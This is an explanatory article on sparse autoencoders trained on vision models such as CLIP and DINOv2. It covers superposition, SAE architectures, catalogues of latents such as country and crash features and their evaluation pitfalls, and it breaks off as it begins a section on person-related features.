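# Sparse autoencoder features in vision models: objects, people and scene properties

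## What a sparse autoencoder finds in a vision model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, in this case a vision model. The vision model turns an image into long rows of numbers, called activations, which other software can use to classify the image, search for it or describe it. These numbers are hard for a person to interpret individually. The SAE learns to rebuild them from a few active units, called latents, out of a dictionary of thousands. A researcher can then look up which images activate a given latent.

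*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives typical examples from CLIP, a widely studied image encoder. The images that most strongly activate one latent are close-ups of koalas, and those that most strongly activate another show parrots. The autoencoder received only CLIP's activations, without labels, and the koala latent emerged as it learned to reconstruct them using only a few latents at a time. As Klotz, Dantas and colleagues recount in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers developed the method on language models before applying it to image encoders, where they look for object parts, textures and attributes. Calling a unit "the koala latent" is still a claim that needs evidence, and stating it exactly requires some technical definitions.

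### From pixels to tokens

Most of these models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each consisting of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned linear map turns every patch into a vector of fixed length (768 entries in the Base size of the model, 1,024 in the Large), and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The model also places one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out identical for every image and does not correspond to any patch.

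The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 24 in the Large. In each layer, an attention step lets every token take in information from every other token, and a small network then processes each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the token instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and autoencoders often take their activations from it. After the last layer, the class token represents the whole image. There is still one patch token per square, but each may now also contain information from other parts of the image.

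The contents of these vectors depend on training, and the two most studied encoders are trained very differently. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. An image encoder produces a vector for each image and a text encoder produces one for each text. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings (which is 1 when two vectors point the same way) and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion false pairings per step. Training therefore favours encoding anything in an image that helps to pick out its caption, and captions mention much besides objects. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had also learned to read text in images, recognise actions and guess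 where a photograph was taken.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model on 142 million images without captions. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher is a slow-moving average of past versions of the student. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the loss pushes the output computed from the student's class token towards the output computed from the teacher's. For a second part of the loss, some patches are hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the student's output for those patches is pushed towards the teacher's. DINOv2's training thus acts on patch tokens directly, whereas CLIP's loss uses a single vector per image. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model trained with text may not learn fine detail. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*,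 describes the successor to DINOv2, which uses Gram anchoring to keep patch-level features from degrading over long training runs. Most of the autoencoder work so far concerns CLIP and DINOv2.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to interpret a vision model is to study its individual units, called neurons, but this only sometimes works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at one orientation, and another that responds to dog heads at any angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite this neuron as much as possible contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so no subtle common factor explains its responses.

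A neuron that responds to several different kinds of thing is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single kind is called monosemantic. CLIP has a neuron that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers, though researchers disagree about how polysemantic ordinary neurons are.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents more properties than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each property a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same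 picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

A network can store more properties than it has dimensions because directions don't have to be exactly at right angles to be useful. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network that was given five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

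This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Interference does little harm when properties are rare, because they seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out weak false signals. Most things one could photograph are absent from most photographs, so they are rare in the way the toy model assumes. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones.

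They also point out that individual coordinates are special only where something in the architecture singles them out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. Nothing does so in the residual stream of a vision transformer. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. Comparing latents with "neurons" in the residual stream therefore means, in principle, comparing them with arbitrary axes.

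*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) formally states the underlying idea, the linear representation hypothesis. An activation x equals Dz, where the columns of the dictionary D are directions and z lists how strongly each is present. There are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few entries of z differ from zero. If real activations meet these conditions, it may be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone. But none of the conditions concerns human meaning, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call them necessary at most. A dictionary could satisfy all three and still consist of directions that no person can name.

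### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into latent values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The number of latents divided by the number of entries in x is the expansion factor. In its simplest form the loss is

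loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active latents' values multiplied by λ. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize the total of both terms over many activations.

Two dimensions and three latents are enough to show what the penalty does. Set the offsets to zero, and let the dictionary directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to rebuild is (3, 4). One solution uses two latents, with values 3 and 4:

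3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), at a penalty of 7λ.

The other uses one latent, with value 5:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), at a penalty of 5λ.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the penalty decides, and the single latent is cheaper.

All three directions have length 1, which the comparison requires. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that without a fixed length, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the dictionary's directions. Replacing (0.6, 0.8) with (6, 8) lowers the value from 5 to 0.5, and replacing it with (60, 80) lowers the value to 0.05, but the code is no sparser.

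If (1, 0) stands for red and (0, 1) for triangular, the sparsity penalty favours a latent for red triangles, whether or not the vision model handles colour and shape separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and describes two related faults. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer fires on some of the cases it should cover. In the paper's language-model example, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate latent for that name. All three faults get worse as dictionaries grow. The sparsity penalty may therefore be part of the reason a latent looks crisp and specific.

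The L1 penalty also shrinks the latent values. With λ = 1, the loss for the single latent is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5. The rebuilt activation is then (2.7, 3.6), which has the right direction but is too short. This shrinkage is one reason people developed newer versions, which differ mostly in how they limit the number of active latents.

- ReLU autoencoders, the original kind, rely on the L1 penalty.
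- TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, and as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes, it lets the researcher fix L0, the number of active latents per input, in advance.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so a crowded image can have more than k active latents and a plain one fewer.
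- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it untouched. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on L0 itself, which avoids shrinkage.
- Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation alone, which pushes the earliest latents to be general. They borrow their sparsity rule from one of the other versions.
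- Matching pursuit picks the direction that fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains for a set number of steps.

For the activation (3, 4), an encoder that uses the dictionary's own directions gives raw values of 3, 4 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5, which comes from the third direction. Matching pursuit also picks the third direction, and subtracting its contribution leaves a remainder of zero.

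Autoencoders described as sparse vary widely in how many latents they activate. The koala and parrot latents come from a study that set k to 20, with dictionaries up to 64 times as wide as the layer, or 65,536 latents for a layer of 1,024. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active latents (2, 4, 8 and so on) without dividing the dictionary. One of their autoencoders left under 1 percent of the variance in CLIP's image vectors unexplained, but about 17 percent of its latents were active on an average image. At the smallest dictionary sizes they trained, 4,096 and 6,144 latents, that is roughly 700 to 1,050 active latents, too many for a person to read through. Their paper uses the symbol L0 for the share of latents that are *inactive*, so higher values mean greater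 sparsity, the reverse of the usual convention.

### Class tokens or patch tokens

An autoencoder trained on class tokens gets one vector per image. Its latents can represent properties of the whole image, such as a season or a kind of event, but they don't show where in the image the evidence is. Training on patch tokens instead gives the autoencoder a vector for every square patch, so it has a couple of hundred times as many vectors to learn from. Its latents can then be drawn as a map over the image, which suits parts and textures.

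A map of where a feature is active in an image can mislead, because a patch token may hold information about the whole image rather than its own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2 percent of DINOv2's patch tokens have roughly ten times the usual vector length. These outliers sit mostly in areas such as plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 42 percent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23 percent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were much better for identifying the model of a car, with 85 percent accuracy from one outlier, compared with 11 percent from one randomly chosen ordinary token and 92 percent from the class token.

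Apparently the network discards the local content of redundant patches and uses the space to store information about the entire image. A patch latent that activates on a square of empty sky may therefore represent something on the other side of the image. The outliers also have a large effect on training because the reconstruction error is squared. The same relative error on a vector ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the loss, unless the researcher rescales the vectors first.

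Darcet and colleagues fixed the problem by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which take over the storage of global information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and gets comparable results by adding registers to a trained model without retraining it. It is worth checking whether a DINOv2 model has registers before trusting a map of its patch latents.

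Ranking whole images by a patch latent is also difficult, because the latent's 196 values per image must be reduced to one. Suppose a latent has the value 8 on one patch of image A and zero on the other 195, and the value 1 on every patch of image B. Image A ranks first by maximum value (8 to 1), but image B ranks first by average (1 to 0.04). The two rules therefore treat a small object and a diffuse texture very differently. Chiaburu and colleagues use the maximum for image-level measures and the average to choose the images from which a language model writes its description of a latent.

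The choice of token can change within a single study. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores latents from autoencoders trained on class tokens, but steers a chatbot's answers with separate autoencoders trained on randomly sampled tokens, because the chatbot processes the image token by token. The scores and the steering results therefore concern different sets of latents.

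### Firing on a thing, firing only on it, and being used

Suppose the sixteen images that activate a latent most strongly all show koalas. We could then make three different claims about the latent, which are easy to confuse.

1. The latent fires on koalas: when a koala is in the picture, the latent is usually active.
2. The latent fires only on koalas: when the latent is active, there is usually a koala in the picture.
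3. The model uses the latent: changing its value changes what the model goes on to do with koalas.

How often a latent fires on koalas can differ greatly from how often the images that activate it show koalas. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show koalas, and that a latent is active on 90 of these and, more weakly, on 400 images of other grey, furry animals. It fires on 90 percent of the koala images, but only 18 percent of the images that activate it show a koala. The sixteen images that activate it most strongly could still all show koalas, since they include neither the weak activations nor the koalas that the latent did not fire on. Feature absorption produces the opposite error. A dog latent may fire only on dogs and still miss many of them, because it is silent on one breed and another latent fires on that breed instead.

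A latent could pass both tests on a given dataset and still respond to something else. If every koala in the collection sits in a eucalyptus tree, a eucalyptus latent will look like a koala latent. Klotz and colleagues raise this objection to all evidence based on correlation with labels. They instead change one attribute of an image, hold the others fixed, and check whether the latent's activation changes.

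Olah and colleagues provided early evidence that certain neurons respond to curves, do so selectively, and are used by the rest of the network. Natural images that excited the neurons contained curves, and so did images optimised to excite them. In tests with synthetic images, the neurons responded little to straight lines and sharp corners, though the researchers conceded that some other rare stimulus might activate them. They also traced the weights forward and found that the curve neurons fed into later units for circles and spirals. This took a great deal of work for one family of neurons, so for dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents, researchers mostly rely on example images and automatic scores.

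Use is the hardest of the three to determine from an SAE, because the loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, not how the rest of the model uses it. If images vary along some direction, a latent for that direction lowers the loss even if later layers don't use it. The meaning of use also depends on where the autoencoder sits. In a middle layer, the model uses a latent if changing it changes what later layers compute. CLIP's final image vector has no later layers, so a latent there can matter only through the comparison with captions or through another system that takes the vector as input.

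## Objects, places and periods: what the most strongly activating images show

Nearly every catalogue of latents starts with a ranking of images. The researcher runs a large collection of images through the vision model and the autoencoder, records how strongly one latent activates on each, and looks at the nine or sixteen with the highest values. If these have something in common, the researcher names the latent after it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe this as common practice for vision models in *From Activation to Intervention*. The method needs no labels and can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for.

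### Italy, taxidermy and image borders

Hugo Fry published an early catalogue of this kind in 2024. He trained an autoencoder on the class token of a Large CLIP model, choosing a late layer because he hoped to find abstract properties there. His training images came from ImageNet-1k, which has over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them animals and everyday objects. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents, and an average of 26 fired on each image. Its reconstructions explained 86 percent of the variance in CLIP's activations, which was less than Fry wanted.

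Some of Fry's latents match ordinary objects, such as mushrooms, border terriers or birds on branches. Others group images that share no object. The top sixteen images for the France latent include the national football team's kit and a Rafale fighter jet, and those for the First World War latent include a biplane and an ocean liner of the period. He also lists latents for Turkey, the 1950s, tennis, taxidermy, museum exhibits, pixelation, *Doctor Who* and animals eating other animals.

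Several of the images seem unrelated to the proposed names at first. One of the top images for Italy is a photograph of a dog, but its watermark includes a web address ending in .it. A penguin appears among the *Doctor Who* images because it is wearing the scarf of Tom Baker, who played the Doctor. These images are fairly good evidence for the proposed names, since no simpler visual pattern seems to link the dog to the other Italian images. The watermark also suggests one way CLIP might identify Italy, since it learned to read text in images.

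Only a small minority of the latents in Fry's dictionary were recognisable. He plotted all the latents by how often they fire, how strongly they fire and their label entropy, which is high when the images that activate a latent are spread evenly over many ImageNet classes. They split into two clusters. Almost all were in a cluster of weakly active latents that fired more or less at random, and the recognisable ones came from the other.

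The encoder directions in the large cluster are nearly parallel, so Fry regards the cluster as one feature repeated thousands of times. He found a similar pattern in a dictionary a quarter of the size, where about 26 latents also fired on an average image but one image activated 6,458 latents, or 39 percent of the dictionary. He suspects that the cause is ImageNet, whose images may vary too little to need more than a fairly small number of latents.

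Gytis Daujotas built a larger catalogue in the same year from 1.4 million ImageNet images. He used the final image vectors of a bigger, openly available version of CLIP, each with 1,280 entries, and a dictionary of 163,840 latents. Only about 58,000 latents, or 35 percent, activated on any of the images. Daujotas thought the 105,000 dead latents might mean that he hadn't trained the autoencoder for long enough. He found latents for dog breeds, times of day, emotions, political activity and organisations.

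He also mapped the top 1,000 latents. Many of the most active ones concerned image borders, compression artefacts and minute differences in light or shadow. Dogs, objects, background scenes and styles came further down the list. Readers who browse a catalogue for its most striking entries see roughly the opposite order, and may misjudge what these dictionaries mostly encode.

Daujotas's reconstructions accounted for 88 percent of the variance, slightly more than Fry's. A commenter on his work pointed out that this figure means little without L0, because an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty can rebuild its input almost perfectly from meaningless latents. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, later measured an autoencoder of Daujotas's and counted more than 10,000 active latents per image, several times the number of entries in the vector it rebuilds. Their threshold for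 "active" was very low (0.001), and Daujotas speaks of hundreds of active latents per image. On either count, an image has far more active latents than in Fry's autoencoder, and a person could read through only a small part of them.

### Brazil, crashes and lamps

Samuel Stevens and colleagues (2025) formed hypotheses from the top images and then tried to disprove them. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on patch tokens from the Base sizes of CLIP and DINOv2, again using ImageNet. One CLIP latent seemed to represent Brazil. It fired on Brazilian imagery but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag, so it does not respond to South American sights or flags in general.

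They ran similar checks on other latents. One fires on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not on the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. Another responds to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. These near-miss tests take little effort and can prove a name wrong, which looking at more top images rarely does. However, each test rules out only one rival explanation, and someone has to think of that explanation first. For example, neither test of the Brazil latent would show whether it also fires on images of Portugal.

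The best-known example in the study is a CLIP latent for crashes. It fires on photographs of car accidents, on crashed planes and on cartoons of collisions, even though these images look very different.

Stevens and colleagues then searched the DINOv2 dictionary for equivalents. They found a latent that fired on the same Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images showed lamps. The top images for a candidate crash latent did not fit the idea of a crash either. Searching for a latent that fires on a few chosen pictures easily produces false matches, because every picture contains many things besides the one the researcher has in mind. Checking the latent's top images can expose these false matches.

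From these comparisons, the researchers concluded that CLIP forms cultural and abstract categories, while DINOv2 divides the same scenes into lower-level patterns such as crumpled metal. They hypothesize that CLIP forms these categories because it is trained on captions. This is plausible, since a caption may well mention Brazil or an accident, and DINOv2 never sees captions. However, the evidence is a handful of examples, and the comparisons start from CLIP latents that someone had already found interesting.

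Failing to find a Brazil latent in DINOv2 is also weak evidence that DINOv2 does not represent Brazil. The information could be spread over several latents, or the autoencoder could have missed it because few ImageNet images depend on it. The scarcity of such images alone can't explain a miss, though, because the CLIP autoencoder learned a Brazil latent from the same images. CLIP and DINOv2 themselves were also trained on different images, so captions are not the only difference between them.

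Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that last difference. They trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and for 20 epochs (passes through the data) each. Only CLIP received the captions. Simple classifiers trained on the two encoders' outputs had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 percent for DINO.

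Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP shared a type of object or some written text, while those similar only in DINO shared colours and style. Pictures of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.71 in CLIP and 0.88 in DINO, so CLIP distinguished the symbols more sharply. For simple patterns such as dots and grids, similarity was slightly lower in DINO (0.478) than in CLIP (0.497).

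This is decent support for the idea that captions push an encoder towards the categories people name. It also complicates Oquab and colleagues' argument that models trained with text may miss fine detail. Liu and colleagues' CLIP was much better than their DINO at telling car models apart (74.7 percent against 54.1) and clearly better on bird species. Perhaps captions help with fine distinctions when those distinctions have names.

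However, Liu and colleagues used no autoencoders, and their training set was a small fraction of the size of CLIP's. Their results also don't cover countries or crashes. The direct test would be to train autoencoders on their two encoders, then look for the concepts from each dictionary in the other.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to treating the models evenly. It fits one shared dictionary to several encoders and identifies the latents that fire for only one of them. The latents specific to DINOv2 concern depth, perspective and geometry. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, and the latents specific to it include one that fires on musical instruments and printed notes and another that fires on the letter C. These are again selected examples, but they fit the same pattern. They also show that DINOv2 has specialities of its own, whereas a search that starts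 from CLIP would find only what DINOv2 lacks.

### What sixteen images leave out

The most obvious weakness of the catalogues is that their compilers choose what to show. Fry says he included only a small subset of the latents he found interesting or amusing. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal are unusually open about their selection in *CLIP ViT L scope*. For each layer, they took the first 100 latents that fired on at least nine images and cherry-picked three to print.

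A person's impression of what looks meaningful can shape the dictionary even before anyone picks examples from it. Stevens and colleagues set the sparsity penalty and the learning rate by looking at the resulting latents. For a follow-up catalogue, Daujotas chose between training runs by sampling pictures of their latents, because he knew of no good measure of interpretability.

Fry's partial remedy was a game on his website. The player sees which latents are active on a hidden image and has to guess what the image is. The image determines which latents appear, so Fry cannot leave out the dull ones. One commenter called the game the only interpretability result in Fry's work that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked. The game is still only a demonstration, because Fry gives no success rate and a player who recognises three latents out of ten may still guess correctly.

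Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal scored latents that nobody had picked by eye. They took two latents at random from the first 100 that met a minimum activity requirement, and for each one showed the language model GPT-4o a grid of the nine images that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o then had to match another image, which activated only one of the two latents, to the right grid. It was correct 73 percent of the time for latents from layer 11 and 91 percent for layer 20, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the grid for a typical late-layer latent does help predict what else will activate it. But two latents chosen at random usually respond to quite different things, so even a rough idea of each is enough to choose the right grid.

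Weak activations are a bigger problem, because almost all activations are weaker than the ones on display. An average image activates 26 of the 65,536 latents in Fry's dictionary, so the average latent fires on about 208 of the 524,288 images he used for his statistics. The 16 images on display are less than a tenth of those 208. For a latent that fires on 1 percent of the collection, 16 images are only 0.3 percent of the images that activate it.

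For each latent, Qin and colleagues took all the images that activated it, however weakly, and computed how similar they were to one another in CLIP's own vector space. For Daujotas's autoencoder, the average similarity on ImageNet was 0.521, against a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. Over the full range of activation, the images for one latent are therefore only slightly more alike than ImageNet images in general. The low threshold probably accounts for part of this. The measure also gives low scores to abstract latents, since a French football kit and a French fighter jet look very different even if a latent correctly groups them as French.

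Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether top images convey what a latent responds to. They randomly sampled 1,000 latents from autoencoders for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They excluded dead latents, latents that fired on more than 0.1 percent of images, and latents with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. For each latent, they assembled pairs of new images that the vision model represented similarly but that activated the latent very differently. They then gave a language model the latent's top images, with the active regions marked, and had it predict which image in each pair activated the latent more.

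It was right between 61 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the encoder and the dataset, while guessing would again give 50 percent. Scores were highest on ImageNet and lower on collections of only birds or only cars. That makes sense, because any bird latent's top images show birds, and the grid does not show whether the latent responds to the plumage's colour, its pattern or the density of that pattern.

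Adding images on which the latent was barely active raised the score in all eight combinations of encoder and dataset. The gain was about 2 points on ImageNet and between 4 and 7 on the birds and cars. Any catalogue could do this with little extra work, since the ranking already includes those images. Adding these images can't separate properties that always occur together. For those, Gu and colleagues experiment on the model instead of reading a ranking, by altering the latent and turning the result back into a picture.

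A grid can also show only images that are in the collection. Fry's grid for Italy contains a surprising number of ambulances and his grid for Harry Potter contains a number of bridges, and he attributes both to the make-up of ImageNet. If a collection has few Italian streets and many ambulances, the grid for "Italy" will show Italian ambulances, and someone who didn't notice the writing on the vehicles could easily name the latent after ambulances.

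ImageNet leans most heavily towards dogs, which make up 118 of its 1,000 classes and more than a tenth of its images. Even with this many examples, Fry found that the top images for his dog latents mix many breeds, so he did not get latents specific to each breed.

The dataset affects which features the dictionary contains, as well as which images appear in the grids. When Fry replaced CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, CLIP became slightly better at matching ImageNet pictures to captions of the form "A photo of a" followed by the label. A commenter suggested, and Fry agreed, that the autoencoder had kept the directions along which ImageNet images differ and discarded others that CLIP needs for the wider internet. If so, anything CLIP represents that rarely appears in ImageNet will be missing from the dictionary, and ranking images by activation can't reveal it.

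The natural response is to train on more varied images. Daujotas's follow-up used 5 million images from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained each of their eight autoencoders on 4.5 million. Web images are closer to CLIP's training data, though they have their own biases.

*ConceptScope* (2025) uses this dependence on data to describe the biases of image datasets. It trains an autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, names the latents from their top images and then uses them to analyse datasets. The names have to be right. If the "Italy" latent had been named "ambulance" in such an analysis, the biases reported for a dataset would include one that came from ImageNet.

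Another way to avoid relying on the image collection is to make images from scratch. Fry generated images that activate a latent as strongly as possible, much as Olah and colleagues had done for neurons. The image for the tennis latent contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters ATP, the initials of a tennis association. The letters fit the proposed name well, though a researcher would probably not have thought to test for them.

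Fry shows pictures built to maximise a latent's activation for only four latents, all of which already had a convincing grid of top images. He found the technique too sensitive to its settings and too computationally intensive to apply to a whole dictionary. Like the top images, these pictures show the extreme end of a latent's range, so they don't help interpret weak activations.

Researchers often mark the squares of an image where a patch latent is most active, but those squares don't always show what the latent is responding to. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) demonstrate this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* by tracing each activation back through CLIP to the parts of the image that contributed most to it. One latent, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The activation came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture,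 and the latent fired only when a frowning face was also present.

They checked the method by starting with a blank image and adding patches back. Adding patches in order of their traced contribution restored the latent's activation faster than adding them in order of how active the latent was at each patch. This was true even for latents that were active on the relevant object, though the benefit was modest. The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, few latents had their most active patches away from the evidence, but at layer 22 about 14 percent did, including latents for "three" and "knight in armour". The marked region is therefore a fair guide for most latents, but the exceptions are concentrated among the abstract latents in late layers, which are the ones that make catalogues interesting.

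The person interpreting the images can also misidentify what they show. A commenter on Daujotas's follow-up noticed that the big cat labelled a tiger in the demonstration image was a leopard. Pictures generated from the autoencoder's latents showed spotted or black cats but never striped ones, so the latents were more accurate than the label.

### Differences between layers and during training

Fry and Daujotas each covered one layer of one model, but later catalogues cover many layers and models. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, includes more than 80 trained autoencoders and gives access to over 75 vision and video models, so researchers can compare autoencoders without first training them.

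The clearest pattern across these collections is that what the latents respond to changes with depth. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) has autoencoders for six of the 24 layers of a Large CLIP model. Latents in the early layers respond to colour, position and simple textures, those in the middle to objects, and those near the end to whole scenes. Its case studies use layer 18, where the latents match objects best. The evidence for this progression is example images, but it agrees with what Han and colleagues found by tracing contributions, since a latent for a whole scene has to draw on many patches.

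The class token has almost no features to catalogue in the early layers. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal recorded 2,048 latents on the class token at layer 2 for half a million images, and only two of them fired on ten images or more. At that depth, the token has had little opportunity to take in information specific to the image. They had too few usable latents to run their sorting test on layers 2, 5 and 8. A dictionary may therefore look empty because of where the autoencoder was placed, and a catalogue of "CLIP's features" always covers only one layer and one kind of token.

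Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) asked when such latents appear in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a very small vision transformer to classify ImageNet images for 300 epochs and fitted separate autoencoders to the class token at different layers and stages of training. They sorted most latents with a fixed rule instead of judging grids by eye. A latent counts as class-specific if its activation for the highest class is more than twice that for the second-highest. It counts as a superclass latent if between two and ten classes stand out from the rest in the same way and all belong to the same immediate category in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

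| Epoch | Active latents | One class | Superclass | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 42 | 903 |

The share of class-specific latents rose from 8 percent after the first epoch to 33 percent at the end of training. Even then, 64 percent of the active latents fitted neither rule. When the researchers looked at the images for these latents, some showed a clear pattern across unrelated classes, as Fry's latents for countries and periods do. Others made no sense to them. The size of the dictionary may also matter, because each autoencoder had 960 latents for a dataset of 1,000 classes, too few for every class to have its own.

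Järve and colleagues also followed individual latents by comparing which images activated them at different layers and epochs. Latents that moved mostly shifted towards earlier layers, so a property that was at first detectable only near the end of the network could become detectable several layers sooner. Most of this movement happened early in training, and the deeper layers settled first.

Latents for single classes multiplied, as expected in a model that learned from class labels. Latents for Brazil or the First World War may not develop the same way in CLIP. Qin and colleagues provide limited evidence on this from a version of CLIP that they trained to be sparse from the start, without an autoencoder. They followed its units from 1 percent of training to the end. Some units developed their concept gradually, while others came to represent something entirely different.

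## People: individuals, faces, roles and groups

A photograph of a person usually contains other clues to who or what it shows, such as clothes, a setting, a caption or a style of photography. A latent that seems to represent the person may respond to only one of these. For example, Fry's grid for *Doctor Who* includes a penguin that wears Tom Baker's scarf but doesn't have his face, so the latent must be responding to the costume or the programme, at least on that image. Researchers have fairly good evidence of latents for visible traits such as beards and glasses. The evidence on gender is mixed, and there is very little on individuals.

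### A face detector learned from video frames

The search for such units is older than CLIP. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contained faces. They trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The loss combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty on small groups of neighbouring units rather than on single units.

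Le and colleagues then tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7 percent of the time. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8 percent, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74 percent, so the unit's real advantage was about 8 points. When they removed frames with detectable faces from the training data and retrained, the best unit reached only 72.5 percent. This strong control shows that the advantage came from seeing faces during training.

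All the test faces came from one collection of photographs and all the other images from ImageNet, so a unit could gain some accuracy by responding to differences in framing or style. The linear filters' score gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is possible from simple cues. The test only measured whether the unit could tell faces from other things, not whether it could tell individuals apart.

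Le and colleagues' autoencoder takes pixels as input, so its face unit is a neuron of the vision model itself. With it, they showed that a face detector can develop without labels. An SAE fitted to CLIP has an easier task, because CLIP has already turned the pixels into something more abstract. A face latent in that SAE is evidence about what CLIP represents.

### Neurons for named people in CLIP

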